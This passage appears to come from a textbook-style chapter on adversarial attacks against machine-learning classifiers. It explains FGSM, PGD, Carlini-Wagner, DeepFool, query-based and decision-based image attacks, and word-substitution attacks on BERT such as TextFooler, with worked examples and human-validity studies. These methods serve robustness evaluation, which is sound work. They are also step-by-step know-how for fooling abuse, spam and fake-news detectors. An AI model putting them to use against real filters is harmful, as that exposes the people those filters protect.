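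FGSM's weakness is that a gradient describes the loss only near the starting image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives FGSM error rates on ImageNet of between 63% and 69%, even though the budgets varied sixteenfold, from 2/255 to 32/255. FGSM does worse on targeted attacks. When Carlini and Wagner chose a wrong label at random from ImageNet's thousand as the target, FGSM reached it for 2% of images, even with a search over ε, while a version that took many small steps reached it for 99%.

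A defence can therefore look strong only because it was tested with FGSM. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a paper that reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. An attacker who can change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every image into the same grey square, and with ten equally common labels, no classifier could label more than 10% of those squares correctly.

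### Many steps, with a limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

The step size is α, and the projection Π brings the image back within the budget whenever a step leaves it. For L∞, the projection clips each value separately. Suppose a pixel has the value 120 on the 0–255 scale, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first four steps take the pixel to 122, 124, 126 and 128. The fifth step would take it to 130, so the projection returns it to 128. It stays there unless changes elsewhere in the image reverse the gradient at this pixel, in which case the next step takes it back to 126. A second clip keeps every value between 0 and 255, so a pixel that starts at 252 can rise by only 3.

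With an L2 budget, the projection shrinks the whole perturbation instead. If the perturbation's length is 0.8 and the budget is 0.5, the attack multiplies every change by 0.625.

PGD usually begins at a random point within the budget, because following the gradient from the original image may lead to a poor result. In a restart, the attack runs again from another random point, and the evaluator counts the image as broken if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points for each of several images. The resulting perturbations were about as far apart as random points but had very similar losses. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better, though they accepted that isolated perturbations with higher loss might exist.

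Their results on a CIFAR-10 model trained to resist PGD show how much the extra steps strengthen the attack. The perturbation budget is 8/255 and the step size is 2/255.

| Attack | Gradients computed per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 1 | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 7 | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 20 | 45.8% |

Testing the paper's MNIST model with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 6.3 points. The model's accuracy was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under one 40-step PGD run, and 89.3% under twenty 100-step PGD runs, which required 2,000 gradients per image. The extra runs and steps lowered accuracy by 3.9 points, compared with 2.4 points for the switch from FGSM to PGD.

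The step size and number of steps have to suit the budget. Seven steps of 0.5 can move a pixel by only 3.5, so with a budget of 8 the attack leaves most of the permitted range unsearched. A pixel that starts at the wrong end of its range, at 112 in the example, needs eight steps of 2 to reach 128. Steps that are too large make pixels jump between the two ends without settling.

*Multiple Perturbation Attack* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2022) combines PGD steps for different norms, choosing for each pixel whether to follow the L1, L2 or L∞ step. The attack cut the accuracy of one robust ImageNet model to 39.4%, against 47.0% for the strongest L∞ test. But it has a separate budget for each norm and can exceed the L∞ limit at some pixels, so the lower figure may come from looser limits as much as from a better search.

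### Searching for the smallest change

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget. It looks for a δ that makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The second is a penalty for not yet having reached the target label. To compute it, the attack uses the raw scores, called logits, that a network produces just before it converts them into probabilities. If *Z* stands for these scores and *t* for the target label, the penalty is

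f = max(highest *Z* among the other labels − *Z* of *t*, −κ)

With κ = 0, the penalty is 3 when the target class scores 2 and the highest-scoring other class scores 5, and it falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. A higher κ makes the attack continue until the target class leads by κ, which produces a larger perturbation and a more confident error.

The constant *c* sets the balance between the two terms. In the four-pixel example, the weights are 2, −2, 1 and −1, the sum *s* starts at 0.4, and the penalty equals *s* while *s* is above zero. With *c* = 0.04, the best compromise lowers *s* only to 0.2, and the label stays A. With *c* = 0.08, *s* reaches zero. The four changes are then −0.08, 0.08, −0.04 and 0.04, with an L2 length of 0.126, compared with 0.2 for the FGSM attack. In a real network, if *c* is too high, the attack reaches the target label quickly but with a needlessly large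 change, so Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest *c* that works. In their main comparison of penalties, they tried 20 values of *c* per image with up to 10,000 steps for each, or up to 200,000 gradients per image.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties, and the usual loss, based on the logarithm of a probability, did worst. It is almost flat around an image that the network classifies confidently and about half a million times steeper near the adversarial example. A penalty weight *c* large enough to change the image at the start is therefore far too large near the end. The best penalties gave perturbations about a third the size of the worst. Using logits also lets the attack work on some models with gradient masking, where the ordinary loss gives no usable gradient.

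Rounding to whole pixel values can undo a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner rounded each result and, if the attack then failed, adjusted one pixel value at a time until it worked again. On ImageNet, their L∞ version could produce any label they chose by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value, a difference of 1 on a scale of 0 to 255.

DeepFool finds small perturbations much faster, but the attacker cannot choose the wrong label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start from a two-label linear classifier, where the shortest path to the boundary has an exact formula:

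δ = −(s / ‖w‖₂²) · w

In the four-pixel example, *s* is 0.4 and the squared length of the weights is 10, so δ is −0.04 times the weights, the same perturbation the Carlini-Wagner attack found by searching. For a real network, DeepFool approximates the network as linear around the current image, takes the step, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. It then enlarges the total change by 2% to make sure the image is past the boundary.

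With more than two labels, DeepFool moves the input toward the nearest boundary, which may not be the one for the second most probable label. Suppose label A's score is 1.0 above B's and 0.6 above C's, so C is the second most probable. If the gradient of the difference between A's and B's scores has length 5, and the gradient for A and C has length 2, the estimated distances are 1.0/5 = 0.2 to B's boundary and 0.6/2 = 0.3 to C's, so DeepFool moves the input toward B.

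DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, it took 0.8 seconds per image, compared with 0.08 for FGSM, and its perturbations were about 25 times smaller in L2 norm. Part of the difference in size arose because DeepFool adapted its perturbation to each image, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave FGSM a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them.

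DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest change that fools a model, and the slower Carlini-Wagner attack often finds a smaller one. On the same CIFAR-10 model, the average L2 size was 0.85 for DeepFool and 0.17 for Carlini-Wagner. Judged by DeepFool's average, the model would look fairly safe at the customary L2 budget of 0.5, although much smaller changes are enough to fool it.

### Leaving the step size to the program

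PGD can miss adversarial examples if the step size is poorly chosen, and the best step size differs between models. Auto-PGD, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), adjusts the step size automatically. The evaluator sets the number of steps, and the program starts with a step size of twice the budget. At planned checkpoints, it checks whether the loss rose in at least three-quarters of the recent steps and whether the best loss has improved. If progress is poor, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far. With a budget of 8, the step size might go from 16 to 8, 4 and 2. The large early steps explore the permitted range, and the smaller later steps refine the result. Each step also keeps some of the previous step's direction, a technique called momentum.

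In the paper's comparisons, PGD with a fixed step size soon stopped improving, while Auto-PGD kept finding higher losses. Tran and colleagues tested three robust ImageNet models and found accuracies 14 to 18 points higher under PGD with 20 fixed-size steps than under AutoAttack, a test suite that includes Auto-PGD. This suggests how much a basic PGD test can miss, though AutoAttack also runs other attacks, so not all of the gap is due to the step size.

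Cinà and colleagues compared 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks, allowing each up to 2,000 passes through the model per image. They scored each attack by how close its perturbations came in size to the smallest found by any attack, and an attack that matched the smallest every time would score 100%. For L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, FGSM 62.9% and the lowest-ranked version of DeepFool 46.8%. FGSM used only about 60 passes, so it can still serve as a first check despite its low score. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size.

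The same attack could also score very differently in different software libraries. On ImageNet under L∞, the original Auto-PGD code scored 39.1%, while another library's version, which used a different loss function, scored 97%. On CIFAR-10 under L1, a third library scored 26% against the original's 90.9%, because it made five random starts by default instead of one and ran out of passes before trying smaller budgets. Anyone who reports an Auto-PGD result therefore needs to state the code, loss function, number of steps and number of restarts.

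### Attacks without gradients

An attacker who can't see the model's parameters can't compute its gradients. One option is a transfer attack, which runs PGD on a substitute model. This requires no queries to the target before the final attempt, unless the attacker uses the target's outputs to train the substitute.

The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the substitute model. On the CIFAR-10 model that Mądry and colleagues trained to resist PGD, seven PGD steps with full access to the model reduced accuracy from 87.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% on examples made with a separately trained copy, and 86.0% on examples made with a copy that had ordinary training. A failed transfer attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence transfer better than those it misclassifies by a narrow margin, so Carlini and Wagner suggest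 raising κ to improve transfer.

If the target returns probabilities or scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient from queries. Nudging each value of a CIFAR image up and down to measure the slope would take 6,144 queries per gradient. Practical methods nudge many values at once in random patterns, but still typically need hundreds to thousands of queries per example, according to Ciosek and colleagues.

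Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, use random search instead of gradients to reduce the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring other label. In each round, the L∞ version picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour channel in it by +ε or −ε from the original image, and queries the model. If the lead falls, say from 2.1 to 1.8, the attack keeps the change. Otherwise it discards the change and tries another square. The attack succeeds when the lead falls below zero. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) describes how the squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so the changes start broad and become finer in later rounds.

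Square perturbations work well against networks that process an image through small local filters, because a uniform patch affects many filters in a consistent way. On ImageNet, Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier L∞ method. It sometimes also beat gradient attacks that had full access to the model. This can happen when the gradients are misleading, because Square Attack uses random search instead of gradients.

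Some systems return only a label, so most small changes to the image don't alter the output, and the attacker can't tell which changes help. A decision-based attack gets around this by starting from an image that the model already labels differently from the original, such as a photograph of a dog when the original shows a cat. The attacker blends the two images and queries the model with the result. If half dog and half cat gives "dog", the next try might be a quarter dog, and so on. Ten such queries locate the boundary between the labels to within a thousandth of the distance between the images.

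From there, the Boundary Attack of Brendel, Rauber and Bethge moves along the boundary by repeatedly taking a small random step sideways and then a small step towards the original cat. It keeps each new image only if the model still misclassifies it. Over many rounds, the dog fades until the image looks like the cat with a faint perturbation. The Boundary Attack has an adversarial example at every stage, but the perturbation may be far over the budget if the attacker runs out of queries early. Later methods query the model at a cluster of points around the boundary and use the labels to estimate the boundary's orientation, so they need many fewer steps.

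### Searching pixel by pixel

Square Attack changes whole blocks, which can leave visible patches and may miss better changes to single pixels. Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GreedyPixel*, search one pixel at a time. Trying every allowed value for every pixel is impossible, so they examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack to see which values mattered. Of the changes, 70.43% were exactly at the limit, +ε or −ε. We would expect this from the linear example, where moving every value as far as possible has the largest effect. Some of the remaining 30% are probably pixels already too close to black or white to move the full distance.

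GreedyPixel therefore considers only the two extremes for each of a pixel's three colour values, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. The attack first uses a substitute model's gradient to rank the pixels by likely influence. It then takes them in that order, queries the target with all eight combinations for the current pixel, and keeps the best one if it lowers the correct label's lead. It stops once the predicted label changes.

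One pass over a CIFAR image takes 8,192 queries, 8 for each of its 1,024 pixels. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, GreedyPixel fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 model on all 1,000 test images, using 1,997 queries on average. Most of this result came from the search itself rather than the order in which it visited the pixels. With the pixels in random order, the attack still succeeded on every image and used 2,220 queries on average.

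Larger images are much harder to attack. One pass over a 224 × 224 photograph takes about 400,000 queries. With a limit of 20,000 queries, GreedyPixel succeeded on 60.0% of photographs against one ImageNet model and 37.8% against another. Raising the limit to 100,000 increased its success rate against the first model to 98.1%.

Wang and colleagues also ran both attacks on three CIFAR-10 models trained to resist attacks. With up to 20,000 queries per image, GreedyPixel's success rates were within half a percentage point of AutoAttack's, even though AutoAttack had full access to the models. For small images at least, hiding the parameters gave these models very little protection against an attacker who could see their scores and send enough queries.

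Wang and colleagues say that after one full pass, no change to a single pixel could lower the loss further. This is certain only if the pass changed nothing, because a late change can make a different choice better for an earlier pixel. Repeated passes help but don't guarantee the best combination.

The attacks without gradients differ in what the target must reveal and how often the attacker has to query it.

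| Attack | What the target returns | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing needed in advance | None before the final attempt |
| Estimated gradient | Scores | Typically hundreds to thousands |
| Square Attack | Scores | One per square tried, often hundreds or more |
| GreedyPixel | Scores, with a substitute to rank the pixels | Eight per pixel tried; 1,997 on average for CIFAR-10 |
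| Boundary Attack | Only the label | Thousands, and often far more for large photographs |

### Changing only a few pixels

Sparse attacks limit how many pixels change (an L0 budget) and often let each one change by any amount. Gradients alone don't solve this problem, because the number of changed pixels moves in whole steps. An early method built up a set of pixels by repeatedly adding the pair that most favoured the target label. Carlini and Wagner instead started with all pixels and removed them one at a time. They ran their L2 attack, fixed the pixel whose change contributed least at its original value, and repeated until the attack failed. For randomly chosen target labels on MNIST, this attack changed 16 pixels on average, compared with 56 for the earlier method.

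The one-pixel attack makes the sparsest possible change to an image by altering a single pixel. Each candidate change is a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The attack creates a population of random candidates, combines existing ones to make new ones, and keeps a new candidate if it fools the model better than the one it would replace. It needs the model's output scores but not its gradients. Changing only one pixel limits what the attacker can do, and one pixel is a tiny part of a large photograph.

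Attacks succeed far more often when they can change a few more pixels. Wang and colleagues tested BruSLe, a sparse attack that also works from the model's scores. It fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 model on 98.7% of images by changing ten pixels, after 367 queries on average. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 98.0% of images by changing 50 of about 50,000 pixels. The changes were easy to see, though. Thirty people looked at examples from several attacks, and none of BruSLe's 50 CIFAR images passed as unaltered. GreedyPixel with a budget of 4/255 changed more pixels, but 47 of its 50 images passed.

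### One perturbation for many images

All the attacks so far compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that causes errors on many images when the attacker adds it to them. To compute one, the attacker collects *N* sample images and looks for a δ within the budget that makes the average loss as high as possible:

(1/N) · Σ L(xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

To compute a single perturbation that fools the model on many images, the attacker can use PGD and average the gradients over a batch of images before each step. Another method goes through the images one by one. If the current perturbation doesn't fool the model on an image, the method uses DeepFool to find the extra change needed, adds it to the perturbation, and projects the result back within the budget.

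For a linear classifier, the best perturbation is the same for every image with the same correct label, because the gradient's signs depend only on the weights and that label. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* tested this on a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s. Adding one pattern to images of one digit and subtracting it from images of the other raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25. In deep networks the gradient varies from image to image, so a shared pattern usually fools fewer images than perturbations of the same size computed for each image.

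A universal perturbation takes more computation to prepare than a perturbation for a single image, but almost none to apply. An attacker can compute it on a substitute model, store it and add it to new images without any further queries. The evaluator has to test it on images that were not used to compute it, because a perturbation can work on the images it was computed from and fail on others.

### Printing, rescaling and compression

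A perturbation that works in a file often stops working once the image is printed, photographed or uploaded to a website. These attacks rely on thousands of small changes adding up, and ordinary processing alters many of them. For example, halving an image's width and height by averaging each two-by-two block of pixels cancels changes of +8, −8, +8 and −8 within a block. JPEG compression discards much of the fine variation that people barely notice, which often includes the perturbation. Printing and photographing an image shifts its colours, blurs it and changes its angle and lighting. Changes of 1 in 255, like those Carlini and Wagner used on ImageNet, have little chance of surviving this.

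To make a perturbation that survives, the attacker includes the processing in the optimization. The method is called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of likely transformations, such as rotations of up to 20 degrees, changes in brightness and several levels of blur, and raises the average loss across them:

average over *t* of L(t(x + δ), y)

Here *t* stands for one randomly chosen transformation. At each PGD step, the attack samples several transformations, computes the gradient through each and averages the results. If the gradient at one pixel is +0.3 in one transformed image, −0.1 in a second and +0.2 in a third, the average is about +0.13 and the pixel gets brighter. Averaging tends to favor changes that help across most transformations over those that help in only one.

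Using several transformations at each step multiplies the computation, since 100 steps with 30 transformations each require 3,000 gradients. It also usually requires a larger perturbation, because the attacker can no longer rely on details that disappear in some views. The attack may still fail if real conditions fall outside the chosen range, as when a pattern prepared for small rotations in daylight is viewed at night or from a steep angle. An evaluator making a claim about printed images therefore has to print some and photograph them.

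## Replacing words to fool a text classifier

Since an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, a word-substitution attack has to find the few swaps that change the classifier's label. A single swap can be enough in a toy sentiment classifier that gives each word of a review a weight, adds the weights, and labels the review positive if the total is above zero. In "great acting, dull plot", "great" has a weight of +1.5, "acting" +0.1, "dull" −0.8 and "plot" 0. The total is 0.8, so the label is positive. Replacing "great" with "fine", which has a weight of +0.4, lowers the total to −0.3 and flips the label to negative.

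Whether the classifier has made a mistake is less clear, because many people would also call "fine acting, dull plot" a negative review. A success rate computed only from the model's labels can't reveal this problem.

### The parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (2020), a software library of published text attacks, builds each attack from a goal, a way of proposing replacement words, a set of constraints and a search method. Its settings for the attack by Alzantot and colleagues are typical.

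| Part | Setting |
|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label |
| Candidate replacements | The 8 nearest words in an embedding space adjusted to group synonyms |
| Constraints | At most 20% of words changed; a maximum embedding distance of 0.5; a language-model check; no word changed twice; no changes to stop words such as "the" |
| Search | A genetic algorithm with 60 texts and up to 20 rounds |

Some constraints, such as the ban on changing stop words, apply before the attack proposes any replacements. Others measure how much the altered text differs from the original. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) describes such constraints as proxies for human judgement, which is slow and expensive to collect.

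Separating the parts makes comparisons fairer, because if two attacks differ only in their search method, a higher success rate means a better search.

### Estimating a swap from the gradient

An attacker with white-box access can use the gradient to score every possible swap at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, developed the method for single characters and then adapted it to words. Near the original word's embedding, the loss is roughly linear, so moving from the old embedding to the new one changes the loss by about

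(new embedding − old embedding) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. HotFlip derives the same quantity from one-hot vectors, which have one entry per vocabulary item, with a 1 for the token present and 0 elsewhere. Swapping token *a* for token *b* subtracts 1 from entry *a* and adds 1 to entry *b*, so the estimated change in loss is the gradient at entry *b* minus the gradient at entry *a*. The model turns a one-hot vector into an embedding by looking up a row in a table. The gradient at each entry is therefore the dot product of that token's embedding and the embedding gradient, which is why the two forms agree.

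Suppose a classifier correctly labels a review containing "dull" as negative. The embedding of "dull" is (−1.0, 0.2), as in the first section, and the gradient of the loss there is (0.5, 1.0). Suppose also that the loss curves downwards, so that replacing "dull" with another word changes the loss by the gradient's estimate minus 0.8 times the squared distance between the two embeddings.

| Candidate | Embedding | New − old | Estimated rise in loss | Actual rise |
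|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow | (−0.6, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| calm | (−0.1, 0.5) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.75 | 0.03 |
| flat | (−1.1, 0.6) | (−0.1, 0.4) | 0.35 | 0.21 |

The estimate ranks "calm" first by a wide margin, but "calm" is the worst of the three replacements. The gradient only describes the loss close to "dull", and "calm" is the furthest from it. A limit on embedding distance, usually used to preserve meaning, would also help here. With Alzantot and colleagues' limit of 0.5, the attack would drop "calm" and rank the other two correctly.

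The estimates are useful because they take little compute. One forward and one backward pass through the model give the gradient at every position in the text. For the ten-token sentence in the first section, the attacker can then score all 300,000 or so single swaps with simple arithmetic, instead of running the model on each one. A sensible compromise is to run the model only on the 50 or so swaps with the best estimates.

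A synonym-substitution attack can be much weaker if it doesn't test each synonym on the model. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, compared ways of choosing synonyms to fool a film-review classifier. Choosing them by a gradient estimate cut accuracy from 86.55% to 37.43%. Querying the model with each synonym and replacing words in the order they appeared cut it to 10.00%. On a news classifier that reads letters instead of words, the gradient estimate did worse than picking synonyms at random.

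The gradient also changes after each swap, so the attacker has to recompute it before choosing the next swap. HotFlip uses beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step (ten in the main experiment) instead of only the best. This can find two swaps that work well together even if neither looked best on its own.

HotFlip was far more successful with characters than with words. Its character version fooled a news classifier on 98% of texts. For words, Ebrahimi and colleagues required each replacement to have the same part of speech as the original and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.8, and they banned changes to stop words. With one or two swaps per text, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the film-review sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. Some of these are persuasive. In one scathing review, replacing "good" with "terrific" in a remark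 about the film's title flipped the label to positive.

### TextFooler, step by step

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed TextFooler for an attacker who can't compute gradients but can see the model's confidence scores. Applied to the toy review, it works like this:

1. Delete each word in turn and record how much the probability of the correct label drops. The toy total of 0.8 gives "positive" a probability of 0.69. Without "great" the probability is 0.33, without "acting" 0.67 and without "dull" 0.83, so "great" comes first. When a deletion flips the label, as this one does, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score.
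2. Ignore stop words and look up the 50 nearest neighbours of the top-ranked word in a synonym-adjusted embedding space. Suppose the list for "great" includes "terrific", "fine", "large" and "greatness".
3. Drop words with a different part of speech, such as "greatness".
4. Put each remaining word into the review and use a sentence encoder to compare the result with the original. "Large acting, dull plot" should score poorly, so the attack drops "large".
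5. Query the model with the texts that are left. "Terrific", with a weight of +1.3, lowers the total only to 0.6, but "fine" takes it to −0.3 and flips the label.

If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that the sentence encoder rates closest to the original. If none does, it keeps the word that lowers the correct label's probability most and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails if it runs out of words. Jin and colleagues give the minimum cosine similarity for a replacement word as 0.7, while Morris, Lifland and colleagues report it as 0.5, so anyone repeating the attack should state which value they used.

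The main target was BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for classification. On film reviews averaging 215 words, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 13.6%. It changed 6.1% of the words, or about 13 per review, and queried BERT 1,134 times for each review.

Most of TextFooler's strength comes from how it ranks words. On a set of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When Jin and colleagues instead picked the same share of words to change at random, accuracy was 68.3%. Removing the sentence-encoder check made much less difference, lowering accuracy from 11.5% to 6.2%.

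The overall success rate may not show which errors the attack causes. On a fake-news detector, Jin and colleagues found it easy to get real articles labelled fake, but much harder to get fake articles labelled real. Someone spreading fake news needs the second kind of error, so an evaluator should report a separate success rate for each.

### Other words and other searches

Later attacks mostly changed the source of candidate words or the order in which to replace words in the text. PWWS, by Ren and colleagues, takes synonyms from the lexical database WordNet. It can also replace a name with another of the same type, such as one place name with another, choosing a name that is common in texts with other labels. In TextAttack's version, the only constraints are that the attack can't change a word twice or replace stop words.

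PWWS also ranks words by how well their best synonym works, because a word may matter a lot to the classifier but have no useful synonym. It measures a word's importance by replacing it with an unknown token, converts the importance scores into weights that add up to 1, and multiplies each weight by the drop in the correct label's probability from that word's best synonym. Suppose the attack can change two words. The first has an importance of 0.30, but its best synonym lowers the probability by only 0.05. The second has an importance of 0.20 and a synonym that lowers the probability by 0.15. The weights are 0.52 and 0.48, so the products are 0.026 and 0.071, and PWWS starts with the second word. On the film-review classifier, PWWS changed 3.81% of words, compared with 14.38% when ordering by importance alone, and cut accuracy further, to 5.50%.

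Synonym lists don't account for context. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, give the example "The restaurant service was poor", where a list might offer "broke" as a synonym for "poor". Their attack hides a word and uses BERT to predict replacements that fit the sentence. As with ordinary embeddings, these can include opposites, so BERT may predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE tries to filter these out with a sentence encoder and a part-of-speech check. It can also insert new words, which makes it much stronger. On one set of product reviews, replacement alone cut a BERT classifier's accuracy from 96% to 36%, and allowing either replacement or insertion cut it to 11%.

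BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible when it uses BERT to generate replacements. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *BERT-ATTACK*, explain this with the sentence "I like the cat". If the attack hid "cat", BERT would have no basis for ranking it above "dog". Leaving the word visible also lets the attack generate candidates for the whole text in one pass through BERT. When BERT splits a rare word into several tokens, the attack tries combinations of replacement tokens and keeps the most fluent. For sentiment tasks it also removes known opposites, although Li and colleagues acknowledge that some opposites and irrelevant words remain.

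Genetic search works on many altered texts at once. It starts with copies of the original, each with a random substitution. It then combines pairs, favouring the texts that most lower the correct label's probability, and makes further substitutions in the results. In the toy review, one copy might replace "great" with "good" (+0.9), for a total of 0.2, and another might replace "dull" with "dreary" (−1.2), for a total of 0.4. Neither change flips the label alone, but a text that inherits both has a total of −0.2, which flips it. TextFooler could find this pair too. Genetic search has the advantage when no further swaps can flip the label after the best first one, because TextFooler never undoes a swap.

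The extra searching is expensive. Li and colleagues compared three attacks on a BERT film-review classifier with 90.9% accuracy:

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries per review | Seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 11.4% | 4.4% | 454 | 16 |
| TextFooler | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 42 |
| Genetic search | 45.7% | 4.9% | 6,493 | 2,582 |

The genetic search took 43 minutes per review, so the comparison tested it on only 50 reviews, against 1,000 for the other two attacks. Its poor result doesn't prove that genetic search is a bad method, because it had stricter limits and only eight candidates per word, compared with TextFooler's 50.

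### Whether people still see the same label

An altered text is valid if people would still give it the original label. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) warned that changing the correct answer too defeats the purpose of the attack, and found that few attacks accounted for this. Validity also depends on the task. Jin and colleagues give the example of replacing "kid" with "girl", which hardly affects the sentiment of a review. But the change matters when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, because "a kid with red hat is running" implies "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running".

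The researchers who designed these attacks had people check some of the altered texts, but only on a small scale. Two judges gave 92% of TextFooler's altered film-review sentences the same label as the originals. Three annotators found the expected sentiment in 84% to 85% of BAE's texts, compared with 90% to 96% of the originals. People's accuracy fell from 91% on original film reviews to 85% on BERT-Attack's versions, and from 90% to 70% when they judged how two sentences were related.

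Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, ran a much larger study, with 378 participants. They used nine word-substitution attacks on models trained on three sets of reviews, two of films and one of services such as restaurants. They drew over 3,000 texts, each up to 50 words long, from 25,283 successful attacks and their originals.

Each participant first saw five altered texts mixed with five unaltered ones, and never two versions of the same text. For each text, they chose a positive or negative label, rated how clear it was, and said whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts and tried to pick out the changed words, knowing how many there were. Finally, they compared those four texts with their originals.

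People gave the original label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the unaltered ones. They judged 60.33% of the altered texts to be computer-altered, but also 21.43% of the unaltered ones. When they knew how many words had changed, they found 52.38% of them. The results varied widely between attacks:

| Attack | Source of replacement words | Original label kept | Judged computer-altered |
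|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Synonym-adjusted embeddings | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| Kuleshov | Synonym-adjusted embeddings | 86.8% | 63.9% |
| TextFooler | Synonym-adjusted embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| FGA, a faster genetic attack | Synonym-adjusted embeddings | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| PSO | Database of word meanings | 63.5% | 68.5% |
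| BAE | Language model | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| CLARE | Language model | 55.4% | 55.9% |

Random guessing between the two labels would match the original half the time, so BAE and CLARE did little better than chance. The four attacks that used synonym-adjusted embeddings did best, and their results did not differ significantly from those for unaltered text. This is consistent with the fact that language models propose words that suit the context, such as "bad" for "good", whether or not they keep the meaning.

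BAE's 55.4% is far below the 84% to 85% in its developers' own check. Heavier editing probably doesn't explain the gap. Dyrmishi and colleagues included texts with up to 40% of their words changed, but found no correlation between the share of words changed and validity. Heavily altered texts did look more suspicious, which probably helped FGA because it could change at most 20% of the words.

Automatic checks were a poor substitute for the participants' judgments. Participants thought the changes had introduced grammatical errors in 40.6% of the altered texts, while the grammar checker LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7%. Garg and Ramakrishnan had noticed a similar problem with sentence encoders. When BAE both replaced a word and inserted another beside it, the encoder rated the results as closer to the originals than when BAE only replaced words, but people found them less natural.

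### Correcting a success rate

Suppose an attack has a reported success rate of 90%. If people give the original label to only 71.86% of the successful texts, the share of attempts that produce a valid adversarial example is

0.90 × 0.7186 = 0.647, or about 65%.

This correction is too harsh, because people also disagreed with the original label on 11.22% of the unaltered texts. If they make the same kind of mistake on altered texts that have kept their meaning, the evaluator can divide by the human baseline:

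0.90 × 0.7186 / 0.8878 = 0.728, or about 73%.

Both figures are rough because the study's texts were chosen to cover different amounts of editing, not to match what each attack usually produces. The average also hides differences between attacks. With the same baseline correction, a 90% success rate becomes about 89% for IGA and 56% for BAE.

Some attackers also need the text to pass as human writing. People accepted 39.67% of the altered texts as human, but the published figures don't include how many of those also kept their label. The share that did both must be between 11.53% and 39.67%, so a reported success rate of 90% would fall to between 10% and 36%.

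An evaluator can make a better correction by asking people to label a random sample of the attack's successes, mixed with unaltered texts from the same source. For a sample of 100 successes with 72% agreement, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish an attack like TextFooler from one like BAE, but not to rank two attacks whose validity differs by a few points.

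### Whether the changes need to look natural

Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that when people check or read a system's text, an attack is a threat only if the text is both valid and natural. A phishing email, for example, may get past a filter but still fail because its strange wording makes the reader suspicious.

In *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) argue that altered text doesn't always need to read naturally, much as Gilmer and colleagues did for images. People who post abuse don't mind if readers notice the altered words, and they already use deliberate misspellings. Chen and colleagues care more about fooling the detector, preserving the harmful meaning and using few queries than about keeping changes small and text fluent. They accept that fluency matters more for spam and fake news.

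The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Both require the text to keep the meaning the attacker wants to convey, and Dyrmishi and colleagues also say the right criteria depend on the threat model. Naturalness is important when the attacker has to deceive the reader, but much less so when they only have to deceive the filter. An evaluator who measures robustness for its own sake still needs validity, because otherwise there is no mistake to count.

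Chen and colleagues also object to the usual test data. Most attack papers they surveyed used tasks such as sentiment analysis, which nobody has much reason to attack. They assembled Advbench, a collection of ten datasets for detecting misinformation, fake reviews, abuse, spam and leaks of sensitive information. They then ran existing attacks against BERT, showing the attacker only the predicted label, not the confidence scores.

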